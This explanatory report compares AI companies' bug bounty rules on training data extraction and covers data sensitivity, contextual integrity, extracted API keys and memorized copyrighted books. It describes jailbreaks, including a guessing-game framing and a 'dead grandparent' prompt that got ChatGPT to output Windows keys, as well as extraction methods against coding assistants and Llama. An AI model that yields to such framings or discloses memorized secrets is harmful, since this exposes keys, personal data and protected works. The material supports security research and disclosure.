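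Microsoft calls extraction training data reconstruction. In its example, an attacker generates "a sufficiently accurate copy" of one or more training records, which the attacker could not have made without the model. This standard is looser than Google's, which requires verbatim text. The grade depends on how Microsoft classifies the training data, from highly confidential to public. The table gives the grades for reconstruction and some related attacks.

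| Attack | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference: working out the unknown part of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Extraction of another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | Critical | Important | Low |

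Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, pays for findings in the company's consumer chatbot according to these grades. For inferential information disclosure, a high-quality report earns $8,000 at Critical, $4,000 at Important and $1,000 at Moderate. A poor report of the same finding earns about a quarter as much, and findings graded Low earn nothing.

Neither Microsoft nor Google would pay for public data such as Dana Whitlock's number, although Microsoft may publicly credit a researcher whose unpaid report leads to a fix. Microsoft's grading and Google's exclusion lead to different results only for general data, which Microsoft grades as Moderate and will pay up to $1,000 for. The Copilot program did not accept Moderate findings until February 2025. A separate Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, which Microsoft ran for participants in a hacking event in February and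 March 2026, paid nothing for them.

Microsoft also pays less for a leak through the model than for one through faulty software. For Copilot findings rated Important, it pays up to $4,000 for inferential information disclosure and up to $6,000 for ordinary information disclosure. Microsoft gives no reason for the difference, and the harm to the victim may be the same, though a software bug is usually easier to reproduce and repair.

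Microsoft's classification ranks the model above any of its training data. It rates querying a confidential model to build a functionally equivalent copy as Critical, but reconstructing training data as Important at most, even when the records are highly confidential. Google seems to rank the two the other way around. Its 2025 program pays up to $5,000 for model theft and up to $15,000 for sensitive data exfiltration, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. But the two companies are closer than these figures suggest, because Google's larger sum seems mainly meant to protect its users' live data. Microsoft also gives a Critical rating to a prompt injection (an attack that smuggles instructions into a model's input) if it takes another user's data without the victim clicking anything. The limit of Important applies to querying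 a model to infer its training data or extract another user's input.

Microsoft has revised the classification since November 2024. In September 2025 it removed the model manipulation category from the Copilot awards to match the new version. Inferential information disclosure stayed in the awards, but the grades within that category may have changed.

The second complication, which could matter more in practice, is that Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI and lists them among the issues that typically earn no Copilot award. If Copilot produces memorized text while running on an OpenAI model, Microsoft could reasonably decide that the flaw is OpenAI's. The researcher would then have to report it to OpenAI, under much less favorable rules.

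### Meta names extraction without a condition

Meta's program has the broadest wording. As of April 2026, it invited reports of privacy or security issues in Meta's large language models, "including being able to leak or extract training data". It mentions model inversion (working backward from a model's outputs to the data behind them) as one possible tactic. Unlike Google, Meta does not require the data to be sensitive or non-public.

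A finding in scope does not always earn money. Meta decides payments at its own discretion, based on risk, impact, the number of vulnerable users and other factors. Its minimum payment is $500, but extremely low-risk issues may earn nothing. Meta states no maximum for extraction. The $300,000 figure on the same page is for an invitation-only project on the systems that process private WhatsApp data.

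Meta's treatment of ordinary Facebook data gives some idea of how it might judge a public phone number. Meta tells researchers that usernames, current profile pictures and anything a user has shared publicly are public information, and that seeing them is not a bug. If its staff treat training data the same way, they will accept a report about public text as in scope but decide that the risk is too low to justify a payment. The researcher would get the same result as at Google, with less warning.

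### OpenAI's exclusion and its exception

OpenAI's chatbot was the target of the best-known extraction, but the company's bounty rules are poorly suited to extraction. The July 2024 rules of its Bugcrowd security bounty put the content of model responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further security impact that OpenAI could directly verify on one of its services. A working password for one of OpenAI's own servers would meet that condition, but a stranger's phone number would not. OpenAI said that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a separate form, without payment.

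In the same text, OpenAI made an exception under which it might, "in some very limited cases", reward academic research on model safety and on the disclosure of model weights or training data. Researchers were to email their papers to the company. OpenAI did not specify an amount or criteria. The exception would suit systematic work like that of Nasr and colleagues, but it offers little to a bounty hunter whose only evidence is a screenshot.

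OpenAI has changed the program since then. Its maximum reward was $20,000 in 2024, and the news site DIGIT has since put it at $100,000. The exclusion apparently outlasted the 2024 text, because Piao and colleagues quote a reworded version in which OpenAI describes model issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities". They do not quote the academic exception, so it is unclear whether it still applies. OpenAI also funds related work through cybersecurity grants, and *Security on the path to AGI* makes protection against "unintended exposure of private training data" a priority for them. But these grants pay for proposed research, so they do not replace a reward for someone who has already found a leak.

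### Does the Safety Bug Bounty reach extraction?

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for AI risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The announcement does not mention training data, but two of its provisions might be read as covering extraction.

One provision covers model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information". This could plausibly include some training data, such as any example answers that OpenAI paid specialists to write and has kept private. Text that OpenAI collected from the public web is harder to call proprietary, since it belongs to other people and anyone can read it. The provision therefore seems more likely to protect OpenAI's trade secrets than the privacy of people in the training data.

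The other provision lets OpenAI reward flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A method that reliably produced private addresses would fit the harm requirement. The remediation requirement is harder to meet, because removing a memorized passage from a model is not a discrete step. But a company can block a particular attack, as OpenAI did with at least one form of the divergence attack. So a report of a new extraction method with a recognizable pattern has a better chance of a reward than a report that the model has memorized a particular page.

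OpenAI also excludes general bypasses of its content rules that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. One of its examples is a jailbreak that returns information "easily findable via search engines". Extraction is not necessarily a jailbreak, but the same reasoning would apply to Dana Whitlock's number. The program probably covers extraction of confidential material in principle but excludes most of what researchers have extracted so far. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programs, so a researcher who submits to the wrong one may still get a reward.

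Security researchers often want a CVE number as well as money. The number identifies a finding in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities and gives it a permanent public record. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, dated November 20, 2025, excludes safety issues that consist of model behavior or content (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, as opposed to flaws in software it distributes. An extraction from ChatGPT would probably be ineligible on both grounds, so it would most likely not appear in the catalog even if OpenAI paid a reward for it.

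### Anthropic, xAI and Amazon

None of these three companies names extraction in its published terms or announcements. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 7, 2026 limits the program to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and puts "issues related to model content and responses" out of scope. Its examples are jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (plausible outputs that the model made up). Accurately recited training data is not among these examples, but it is a model response, so the exclusion probably applies. Anthropic gives an email address for safety concerns about its models but does not promise payment for reports. A server error that showed one customer another customer's chats would be in scope, because it would be a flaw in the infrastructure.

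Anthropic has a second bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, with a much larger advertised reward. As of May 2026, it offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of prompts, but the jailbreak must reveal detailed, harmful information about biological threats. The program's 2024 predecessor covered a wider subject but was also unsuitable for reporting a leaked phone number. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic accepted only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs.

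xAI, the developer of Grok, also separated the two kinds of report as of February 2026. Its safety team took reports of "model safety issues" by email, while its security bounty paid up to $20,000 for a critical vulnerability. The security program excluded vulnerabilities that do not affect xAI's users or employees. xAI gave self-exploitation as its example, so it was probably thinking of people who attack their own accounts. Read literally, though, the exclusion also removes most victims of training data extraction, who are in the data because they once appeared on a web page.

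Amazon's bounty for its Nova models is open only to invited researchers. CyberScoop reports that it covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and model vulnerabilities with "real-world exploitation potential". The last category could include extracting something exploitable, such as a working access key. Rewards range from $200 to $25,000, according to a summary of the company's announcement, *Amazon launches private AI bug bounty to strengthen Nova models*.

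### 0DIN's $5,000

A researcher can also report an extraction to someone other than the model's maker. 0DIN is a bounty program run by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. It pays for flaws in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and uses the findings in security products that it sells. It offers money for extraction more explicitly than any other program. On December 4, 2026, its overview page, *AI Bug Bounty*, listed "exfiltration of training data" as a High severity finding worth $5,000, with no condition about how sensitive the data is.

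The more detailed terms do not support it. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, as of June 2026, divides model flaws into five categories:

- disclosure of a model's weights, at $15,000
- content manipulation, at $5,000
- escape from the environment in which a model runs code, at $2,500
- jailbreaks, at $500 to $1,000
- extraction of the system prompt (the instructions that a developer gives the model), at $100

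Training data fits none of them. A companion page for apps, 0DIN's *Program Scope* as of April 2026, offers $1,000 to $5,000 for a "read violation", in which an attacker makes an app disclose files, emails, keys or another user's data. This covers information the app can reach while running, and the attack must begin with a prompt injection. 0DIN's terms, updated on October 2, 2026, also have no category for training data, though the list is explicitly incomplete and all payments are at the program's discretion.

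The overview page is also wrong, or at least inconsistent with the detailed page, about the price for system prompt extraction. It lists this at the $2,500 level, while the detailed page offers $100 and marks the category as not applicable for every model listed. The $5,000 for training data may therefore be unreliable too. However, the overview is the most recent of these pages, so Mozilla may have added extraction since June. Researchers can check by sending 0DIN a short summary first, as it recommends. 0DIN promises to reply within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely price range.

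### The rules side by side

The last column gives the most each program could pay for extraction under its published terms. Where a company has published only a general maximum, the table gives that figure and labels it.

| Program and date of rules | Is extraction named? | Main condition | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Abuse program, March 2025 (no longer used for AI reports) | Yes | Sensitive and non-public data | $13,337 |
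| Google, AI program, October 2025, as described by SecurityWeek | Apparently not | Would have to count as sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot, April 2026, with grades from November 2024 | Yes, as training data reconstruction | Data must be more than public | $4,000 |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | None stated, but payment depends on risk and impact | No maximum stated; at least $500 if paid |
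| OpenAI, security bounty, July 2024 | Only in the exception for academic research | "Very limited cases" | No amount stated |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | No | Perhaps proprietary information, or a direct path to user harm | No amount in the announcement |
| 0DIN, overview, December 2026 | Yes, but not in the detailed terms | None stated | $5,000 |
| Anthropic, security bounty, May 2026 | No | Model responses are out of scope | Probably nothing |
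| xAI, February 2026 | No | Must affect xAI's users or employees | $20,000 general maximum |
| Amazon Nova, invitation only, as described by CyberScoop | No | Real-world exploitation potential | $25,000 general maximum |

The amounts are maximums for the best report of the most severe case. The higher general maximums are the least informative about extraction, because the companies that offer them have not mentioned it. Among programs that name extraction and state an amount, the maximums range from $4,000 to about $13,000, and the $13,000 figure comes from rules that Google has replaced.

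### What companies have actually paid

Neither these rules nor Google's December 2024 review of its first year of AI bounties documents a payment for extracted training data. The review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), names training data exfiltration as one of several new classes of bug. It reports that Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000, but does not break the money down by type of bug. By October 2025 the total for AI bugs had passed $430,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which also gave no breakdown.

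This is weak evidence that nobody has been paid. Companies often keep individual awards private, and both sides have good reason not to publicize a report of leaked personal data. Google's first-year figures suggest the size of an ordinary award for an AI finding. About one report in six, or 23 or 24 in total, led a product team to make a change. If Google paid only for those, the average award was a little over $2,000.

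## When is extracted information sensitive enough to qualify?

In October 2023 Google agreed to accept extraction of "sensitive, non-public information" without defining "sensitive" or "non-public". Since October 2025, extraction has probably fallen under a category that SecurityWeek calls sensitive data exfiltration, whose name includes "sensitive" but not "non-public". Microsoft publishes definitions, so its rules are easier to apply to particular findings.

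### Microsoft's four classes of data

Microsoft grades a reconstructed training record by the class of data it contains. The classes come from a separate document about Microsoft's online services. As of April 2026, the company defined them as follows.

| Class | Definition in brief | Microsoft's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confidential | The most critical data of the business, whose disclosure would do significant harm | Payment data, customer data, sales and marketing plans, software tokens |
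| Confidential | Sensitive business data, whose disclosure would do moderate harm | Confidential source code, product release schedules, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Zip codes not associated with an individual, media under a nondisclosure agreement, real-time location data |
| Public | Data designed for public consumption | Published financial results, open source code, videos cleared for release |

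The class of a phone number depends on how Microsoft got it as well as on what it is. If Dana Whitlock, the imaginary plumber, gave her number when opening a Microsoft account, it is customer data and therefore highly confidential. The same number on her website is public, because she posted it for anyone to read.

Some other personal details are harder to classify. Microsoft counts a zip code as general only when it is not tied to a person, so a zip code next to a name presumably ranks higher. It also counts real-time location data as general, probably with anonymous data in mind, since revealing a named person's current whereabouts can be more dangerous than revealing their card number. Email addresses may count as general too, because the same document gives a leak of usernames or email addresses through an external interface as an example of Moderate severity, which is also the grade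 for reconstructing general data from a model.

The definitions fit worst for people who have no dealings with Microsoft. The top two classes are defined by harm to the business or its "shareholders, partners, or customers". Suppose a man posts his former partner's home address on a forum to frighten her, and a model memorizes the post. Her address is not business data in any ordinary sense, and she did not intend it for public consumption. Microsoft can make case-by-case exceptions, so its staff could treat the address as confidential, but a researcher can't predict from the definitions whether they will.

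### The argument from search engines

A company that declines to pay bounties for public information can argue that its model has disclosed nothing new. Anyone who wants a person's published business number can find it faster by searching the web than by coaxing it out of a chatbot. If the company stops the model from reciting the number, the number stays online, so the bounty has not made anyone safer.

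Google applies this reasoning well beyond extraction. Its 2023 criteria exclude harmful uses of an AI product that are "already possible with other tools", such as asking a harmful question that a web page already answers. OpenAI's exclusion of easily searchable information follows the same logic. Neither company seems to have written these exclusions with phone numbers in mind, but both compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. Microsoft makes the same comparison in its example of training data reconstruction, where the copy "would not have been possible without access to the model".

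The volume of extractable text also matters. Nasr and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT alone may hold about a gigabyte of it, so a vendor that counted every public passage with a name in it as a leak would be paying researchers for large amounts of text already available on the web.

For Dana's number the argument seems right to me or anyone else who has used a search engine.

 It is weaker when the page has gone, or when the model's answer contains something that no single page did.

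### Pages that disappear

A model retains text as it was when its developer collected it, even if the source page later changes or disappears. GPT-2 reproduced pages that their owners had already removed. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, warn that putting data into a language model can make it harder to correct or erase. Someone who deletes a page containing their phone number can expect the page to drop out of search results eventually. A chatbot that still outputs the number after that discloses information the search engine no longer shows.

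Both companies' wording allows for this objection if their staff judge whether information is public on the day of the report. Google's criteria don't specify a date. Microsoft's example fits a deleted page, because an attacker could no longer copy the page without the model.

But deletion is rarely complete. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that anyone can download, so a page deleted from its own site may remain in the archive. The page is then still technically public, although hardly anyone would search hundreds of terabytes for it. A company that wanted to reject the report could cite the archived copy.

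In a related case, the security company Lasso found that Copilot could still reach GitHub repositories (online folders of code) that their owners had deleted or made private, because Microsoft's search engine Bing had stored copies. Lasso counted 20,580 such repositories from 16,290 organizations, and more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the issue low severity and called the caching "acceptable". By December 2024 Microsoft had stopped linking to Bing's stored copies in search results, but Copilot could still read them.

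The text came from a search cache, which Microsoft can clear, rather than from a model's parameters. But Microsoft lists software tokens as highly confidential data, and exposing hundreds of them did not raise the grade. Microsoft may have given more weight to the repositories having once been public. If it treats training data the same way, a phone number from a deleted page would earn no bounty.

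### Facts that are harmless apart

*Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on a roundtable discussion, distinguishes a model that outputs private data from one that combines scattered data into new, "emergent" private information. For example, Dana's website might give her working hours, a planning notice might give her home address, and a running club's results might show where she is every Saturday morning. Each page does her little harm alone, but a burglar could use an answer that combines them to learn when she is likely to be away from home.

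Medical records are a more serious example because a patient's name and a diagnosis may each be harmless until someone connects them. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment on models trained on clinical notes, in which more than 4 percent of generated sentences that named a patient also contained one of that patient's true conditions. That figure alone doesn't prove that the models memorized the connection, because a common condition will sometimes match by chance.

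*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* reports extracting 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses associated with GitHub usernames from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. If a user had listed the address on the same GitHub profile, Copilot revealed nothing that a visitor couldn't already read there. But if the address came from elsewhere, Copilot may have identified someone who was using a pseudonym.

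The bounty rules mostly can't accommodate this objection. Google's 2023 criteria require "verbatim training examples", and a combination of facts from three pages is not a training example. Microsoft's attribute inference category comes closer, but its grade depends on the class of the training data, so inferences from public pages rate Low however revealing they are together. The vendors' argument also has some force here, because a patient searcher could have found the same three pages, although the model removes the labor of doing so.

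### Information in the wrong setting

Carlini and colleagues' concern about the GPT-2 sample rests on contextual integrity, a view the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain how people can lose privacy in public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she discussed closed-circuit cameras, shopper cards and other surveillance that reveals no secrets in the usual sense. She argued that each social setting has its own norms about what information people may collect and pass on, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. In a passage from her later book *Privacy in Context*, excerpted by Internet2, she says people care more that personal information "flows appropriately" than about controlling it or restricting access to it, and she denies that the right to privacy is a right to either.

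This differs from confidentiality, which requires that someone has broken a restriction. Brown and colleagues apply the theory to language models using five features of an information flow: the person the information concerns, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of them may change what people expect.

Suppose Dana's sister posts Dana's home number on a neighborhood page so that parents can arrange rides to school. The person is Dana, the sender is her sister, the recipients are neighbors, the information is a phone number, and the terms are that people use it for rides. If a chatbot then gives the number to a stranger who wants to complain about a boiler, the person and the type of information are the same, but the sender, recipient, and terms have changed.

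Brown and colleagues point out that publicly available information was not necessarily meant to be public, since people sometimes post information to violate another person's privacy. They also treat a private person's phone number as sensitive and a company's as harmless, a distinction that neither Google nor Microsoft states explicitly.

Two news stories from 2026 suggest how a phone number can cause harm when AI gives it out in the wrong context. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man named Fernando who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, because Gemini and ChatGPT had mistakenly given them his number. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, Monitor's reprint of an article by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, opens with a Reddit user who got calls for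 about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, apparently because Google's generative AI had misdirected them.

Neither story shows that a model had memorized the number. Two companies' chatbots are unlikely to have invented the same digits independently, so Fernando's number probably came from a shared source. But the chatbots could have read it in a live search. The harm came more from attaching the number to the wrong business than from exposing it. A search engine that listed his number on an unrelated page would not have sent him patients. A bounty program could still reject both reports, either because the number was public or because the answer was false and therefore a content issue.

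Contextual integrity is hard to turn into a triage rule. Nissenbaum (2007) offers it as a framework for judging flows of information rather than a full definition of privacy. To apply it, a vendor's staff would have to find out where a passage first appeared and what its writers and readers expected, which they often couldn't tell from the passage alone. Brown and colleagues accept that these judgments need information from outside the text, and conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. By that standard, the fault lies in how the developer collected its data, and paying bounties for reports of individual phone numbers would not fix it.

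Contextual integrity has few opponents as a theory. Even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, reports finding no dissenters among the scientists it reviewed. Its use in this field is more contested, as the title of *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) shows. Microsoft's phrase "designed for public consumption" leaves slightly more room for the theory than Google's "non-public" because it raises the question of why someone published the information, not just whether a search can find it.

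### Four findings under the two companies' wording

The table applies Google's October 2023 criteria and Microsoft's definitions to four hypothetical findings. The results are interpretations of the wording, since neither company has published decisions on similar cases.

| Extracted text | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Business email signature on a live page | Excluded as public | Public, so Low |
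| Private person's phone number from a deleted page | Arguable | No class fits; perhaps general, so Moderate |
| Passage from a user's private chat that the company used in training | Accepted if the content is sensitive | Highly confidential, so Important |
| Working access key from a public code repository | Excluded as public | Highly confidential or public, depending on the reading |

The signature is the easiest to reject because its owner sends those details to everyone they write to, and anyone can read them on the page. ChatGPT produced a similar one under the divergence attack. The owner might reasonably object that fewer people receive their emails than use ChatGPT, but that difference doesn't matter under either company's wording.

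The deleted phone number is harder to classify. It is plausibly sensitive because it belongs to a private person who has tried to withdraw it, but Google's decision would depend on whether an old or archived page still makes it public. At Microsoft, it isn't customer data, because it came from the web. "Not meant for public consumption" describes it fairly well after the deletion, which suggests the general class, although that class is for business data. It would help for a researcher to explain when the page disappeared and whether copies remain.

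Both companies' rules seem designed to cover private chats. A user who lets a company train on their conversations has not agreed to let strangers read them. The two standards differ when a chat contains little sensitive information. Google could reject a finding that exposes a request for a pancake recipe, which is nonpublic but hardly sensitive, while Microsoft lists customer data as highly confidential regardless of its content.

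Whether a finding qualifies can also depend on how closely the output matches the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that models can alter memorized text just enough that it no longer matches the original. If a model retells a user's medical history with a few words changed, the user loses as much privacy as if the model had quoted it exactly. Google's requirement of verbatim text would exclude that output if staff applied the rule literally, while Microsoft's looser standard would probably cover it.

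A chat may also expose someone other than its author. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells her friend Bob about her divorce and Bob discusses it with Charlie, so deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in Bob's. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a brother's illness could expose the brother in the same way. An extracted private chat has the best claim to a reward but is the hardest finding for an outsider to prove, because nobody can look up a private chat on the web.

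The access key is the hardest example to classify under the two companies' definitions. It is a string of characters that identifies a customer to an online service, and anyone who has it can act as that customer or run up charges. Disclosing it does harm even if it is already public. Google requires information to be both sensitive and nonpublic, so a key that is already public does not qualify. Microsoft lists software tokens as highly confidential and open source code as public, so a token inside open source code fits both classes. The token could do significant harm, which supports the higher class, but an attacker could have copied it from the code without using the model.

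### Do extracted keys still work?

Working keys are common on the public web. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding exposed secrets. The company searched the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. It tested each possible key or password against the service it belonged to and found 11,908 that still worked. Nearly 1,500 were keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp. Attackers could use these keys to send phishing messages in a company's name.

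Sixty-three percent of the working secrets appeared on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times. Such repetition makes memorization more likely. But Truffle Security scanned a dataset, not a model's output, and a developer may filter the data before training. The result also supports the vendors' argument, because an attacker who wants working keys can scan the archive directly, as Truffle Security did, and get thousands of them already tested.

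Studies of coding assistants have recovered far fewer. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) took public GitHub files that contained credentials, removed the credentials and had coding assistants fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot returned 2,702 plausible strings. The researchers found 200 of them, about 7 percent, on GitHub, but did not test whether those still worked. They tested only three types of key, all for sandboxes, which are test environments with no real money or customers. Two keys worked, but neither was secret, since both were examples from the payment company Stripe's public documentation.

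Newer models still produce such strings. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows six keys from three systems: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Five were for DeepSeek's services and one was for Google's. All six matched code on GitHub, so the models are very unlikely to have invented them. The researchers did not try the keys, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether they had expired or whether some were dummy keys copied from a tutorial.

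The GitHub matches are good evidence of memorization, but they are equally good evidence that the keys were public, so they count against a bounty as much as for it. Without such a match, a string that looks like a key is weak evidence of a real one. Even in controlled tests by Zhao and colleagues, on models they had trained on known keys, only about 24 percent of the plausible candidates for Google keys and about 2 percent of those for OpenAI keys were real. Microsoft considers inference findings only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", so a list of untested strings might not qualify.

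Unlike a phone number or an address, a key can be cancelled by its owner. Truffle Security contacted the services whose customers were most affected, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Revoking or replacing a key protects its owner against every copy, including those in the model and on the original web page. Someone who finds a stranger's key in a chatbot's output will probably do more good by telling the service that issued it than by sending a bounty report to the chatbot's maker.

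### The Windows product keys

In July 2025, 0DIN published a case that looked like a leak of secrets. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) described how a researcher presented a request for Windows product keys to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as a guessing game. ChatGPT normally refused to give out these keys, which activate Microsoft's operating system, but it gave some during the game, and Figueroa reported that they were valid.

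Figueroa also wrote that the keys were not unique and were "commonly seen on public forums". By that account, ChatGPT had broken its own content rules without revealing a secret, so he presented the case as a jailbreak. But according to TechSpot, he told The Register that one of the keys was a private one owned by the bank Wells Fargo. TechSpot also found that ChatGPT had since begun to refuse the request.

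Both accounts may be true. A company can own a key that an employee or a software pirate has posted on a forum, and ChatGPT could have learned it from there. So even if Wells Fargo owned the key, it may no longer have been secret when ChatGPT produced it. To settle that, someone would have to show how they traced the key to Wells Fargo and whether it had appeared online before. Figueroa responsibly redacted the key in his article, so readers can't check either point.

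A working key doesn't prove much by itself either. Earlier, people got ChatGPT to produce Windows keys by asking it to imitate a dead grandparent. Infopackets' *Dead Grandparents Overcome AI Content Filters* explained that most of the Windows 10 and 11 keys gave only limited access to the system. Windows Central reported that several users who got Windows 7 keys the same way called them useless. Windows may accept a key that thousands of people share, so a key's validity can mean much less than a bank password's.

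The published evidence doesn't show whether the Wells Fargo key was already public. If it wasn't, the key would be a strong example of a model disclosing a company's secret. If it had been on a forum for years, Google's exclusion of public information would cover it, and Microsoft's staff would face the same conflict as with an access key in open source code.

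## Why does reproducing copyrighted text not qualify?

Nobody outside the case can tell whether the Wells Fargo key was still secret when ChatGPT produced it, but a bestselling novel is clearly not secret. If a chatbot recited ten pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, most bounty programs would pay nothing, even though anyone could check the pages against a printed copy and a match that long is about the best evidence of memorization an outsider can get.

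### The written exclusions

In its October 2023 criteria for AI bugs, Google excluded "findings in which products return content appearing to be copyright-protected". It treats these as content issues and asks people to report them through a separate channel. Google repeated the exclusion in the March 2025 version of its Abuse program rules. According to Expert Insights, copyright infringement, like hate speech, still belongs in the ordinary feedback channels under the AI program that followed in October 2025.

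Because of the words "appearing to be", Google's staff don't have to decide whether a recited passage infringes copyright. That depends on who owns the passage, whether the copyright has expired, and whether a license or legal exception covers the use, and bug triage is poorly suited to settling these questions. But copyright arises automatically in almost any original writing, including private emails and doctors' letters, so read literally, the phrase would exclude much of the sensitive text that Google accepts under its extraction category. Google presumably means to exclude only findings in which copyright is the sole complaint.

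0DIN decides model by model whether copyright violations qualify. As of June 2026 it excluded them for five of the 41 models it named: Amazon's Nova, IBM's Granite, NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron, and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.2. All five exclusions concern jailbreaks. 0DIN listed no such exclusion for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A researcher who gets GPT-5.5 to recite a song it normally refuses to recite might therefore earn a reward, though for bypassing the refusal and not for extracting the memorized song. The same jailbreak on Grok 4 would earn nothing.

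Other companies' broader rules mostly lead to the same result. OpenAI's 2024 rules and Anthropic's 2026 rules exclude model responses, so a recited chapter would not qualify. Microsoft would probably treat a published novel as public data and pay nothing. Meta might accept the report as in scope but would be unlikely to pay, because a recited novel puts no user at risk.

### Copying and disclosure

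Security teams traditionally protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (people who need it can get it). A chatbot that recites a published novel harms none of them. Anyone could already read the book, its text is unchanged, and the chatbot still works. Copyright instead protects the owner's control over who makes copies, even after millions of people have read the work.

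If an intruder breaks into an online bookshop and downloads the same novel without paying, the shop has a security flaw, even though the text is no secret, because the intruder got past a restriction on the server. By contrast, a chatbot user who asks for the novel's next paragraph is using the product as intended. The model may refuse to recite books, but companies generally class getting around a refusal as a jailbreak.

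Reciting a novel also harms a different party, its author or publisher, who may never have used the chatbot. A bounty pays whoever found the problem, but the author can sue. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, even without proof of the actual loss, and that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model itself.

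No company gives litigation as a reason for its exclusion, but their lawyers have very likely considered it. By confirming and paying for a report that its model reproduced a novel, a vendor would give the novelist useful evidence. Plaintiffs do look for such evidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes inquiries from actual and prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite one extraction study in court.

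Duplicate reports would also be a practical problem. Brown and Jaycox explained that Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they typically affect only the user's own session and partly because staff can't easily tell which ones are duplicates. Duplicates would be at least as hard to identify with books. If one person reported the first chapter of a novel and another reported the second, Google would have to decide whether it had received one finding or two, and then do the same for every other book the model has memorized.

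### How much of a book comes out?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. With the parameters in hand, the researchers could calculate how likely a model was to recite a passage, without waiting for it to do so. They took 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities of the 50 that should follow:

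$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

Such a product is usually very small. Even a model that assigns every correct token a probability of 90 percent has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting all 50 right. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries. They repeated the calculation every ten characters until the end of the book.

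Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Extractable passages covered about 96 percent of the book, and passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43 percent. The same model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages in a random sample from Books3, so a low average can hide a few books that the model has largely memorized. Those books were often popular, so the text a model reproduces best tends to be the least secret.

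The results also depend on how much of the book the tester supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. To check whether longer prompts would make any text predictable, the researchers tried books from 2025, which Llama could not have trained on. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in those books counted as extractable at any prompt length.

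The researchers then tried to recover a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the opening line of *Harry Potter*, and kept feeding its own output back to it. Their software followed several likely continuations and kept the most probable, and it inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

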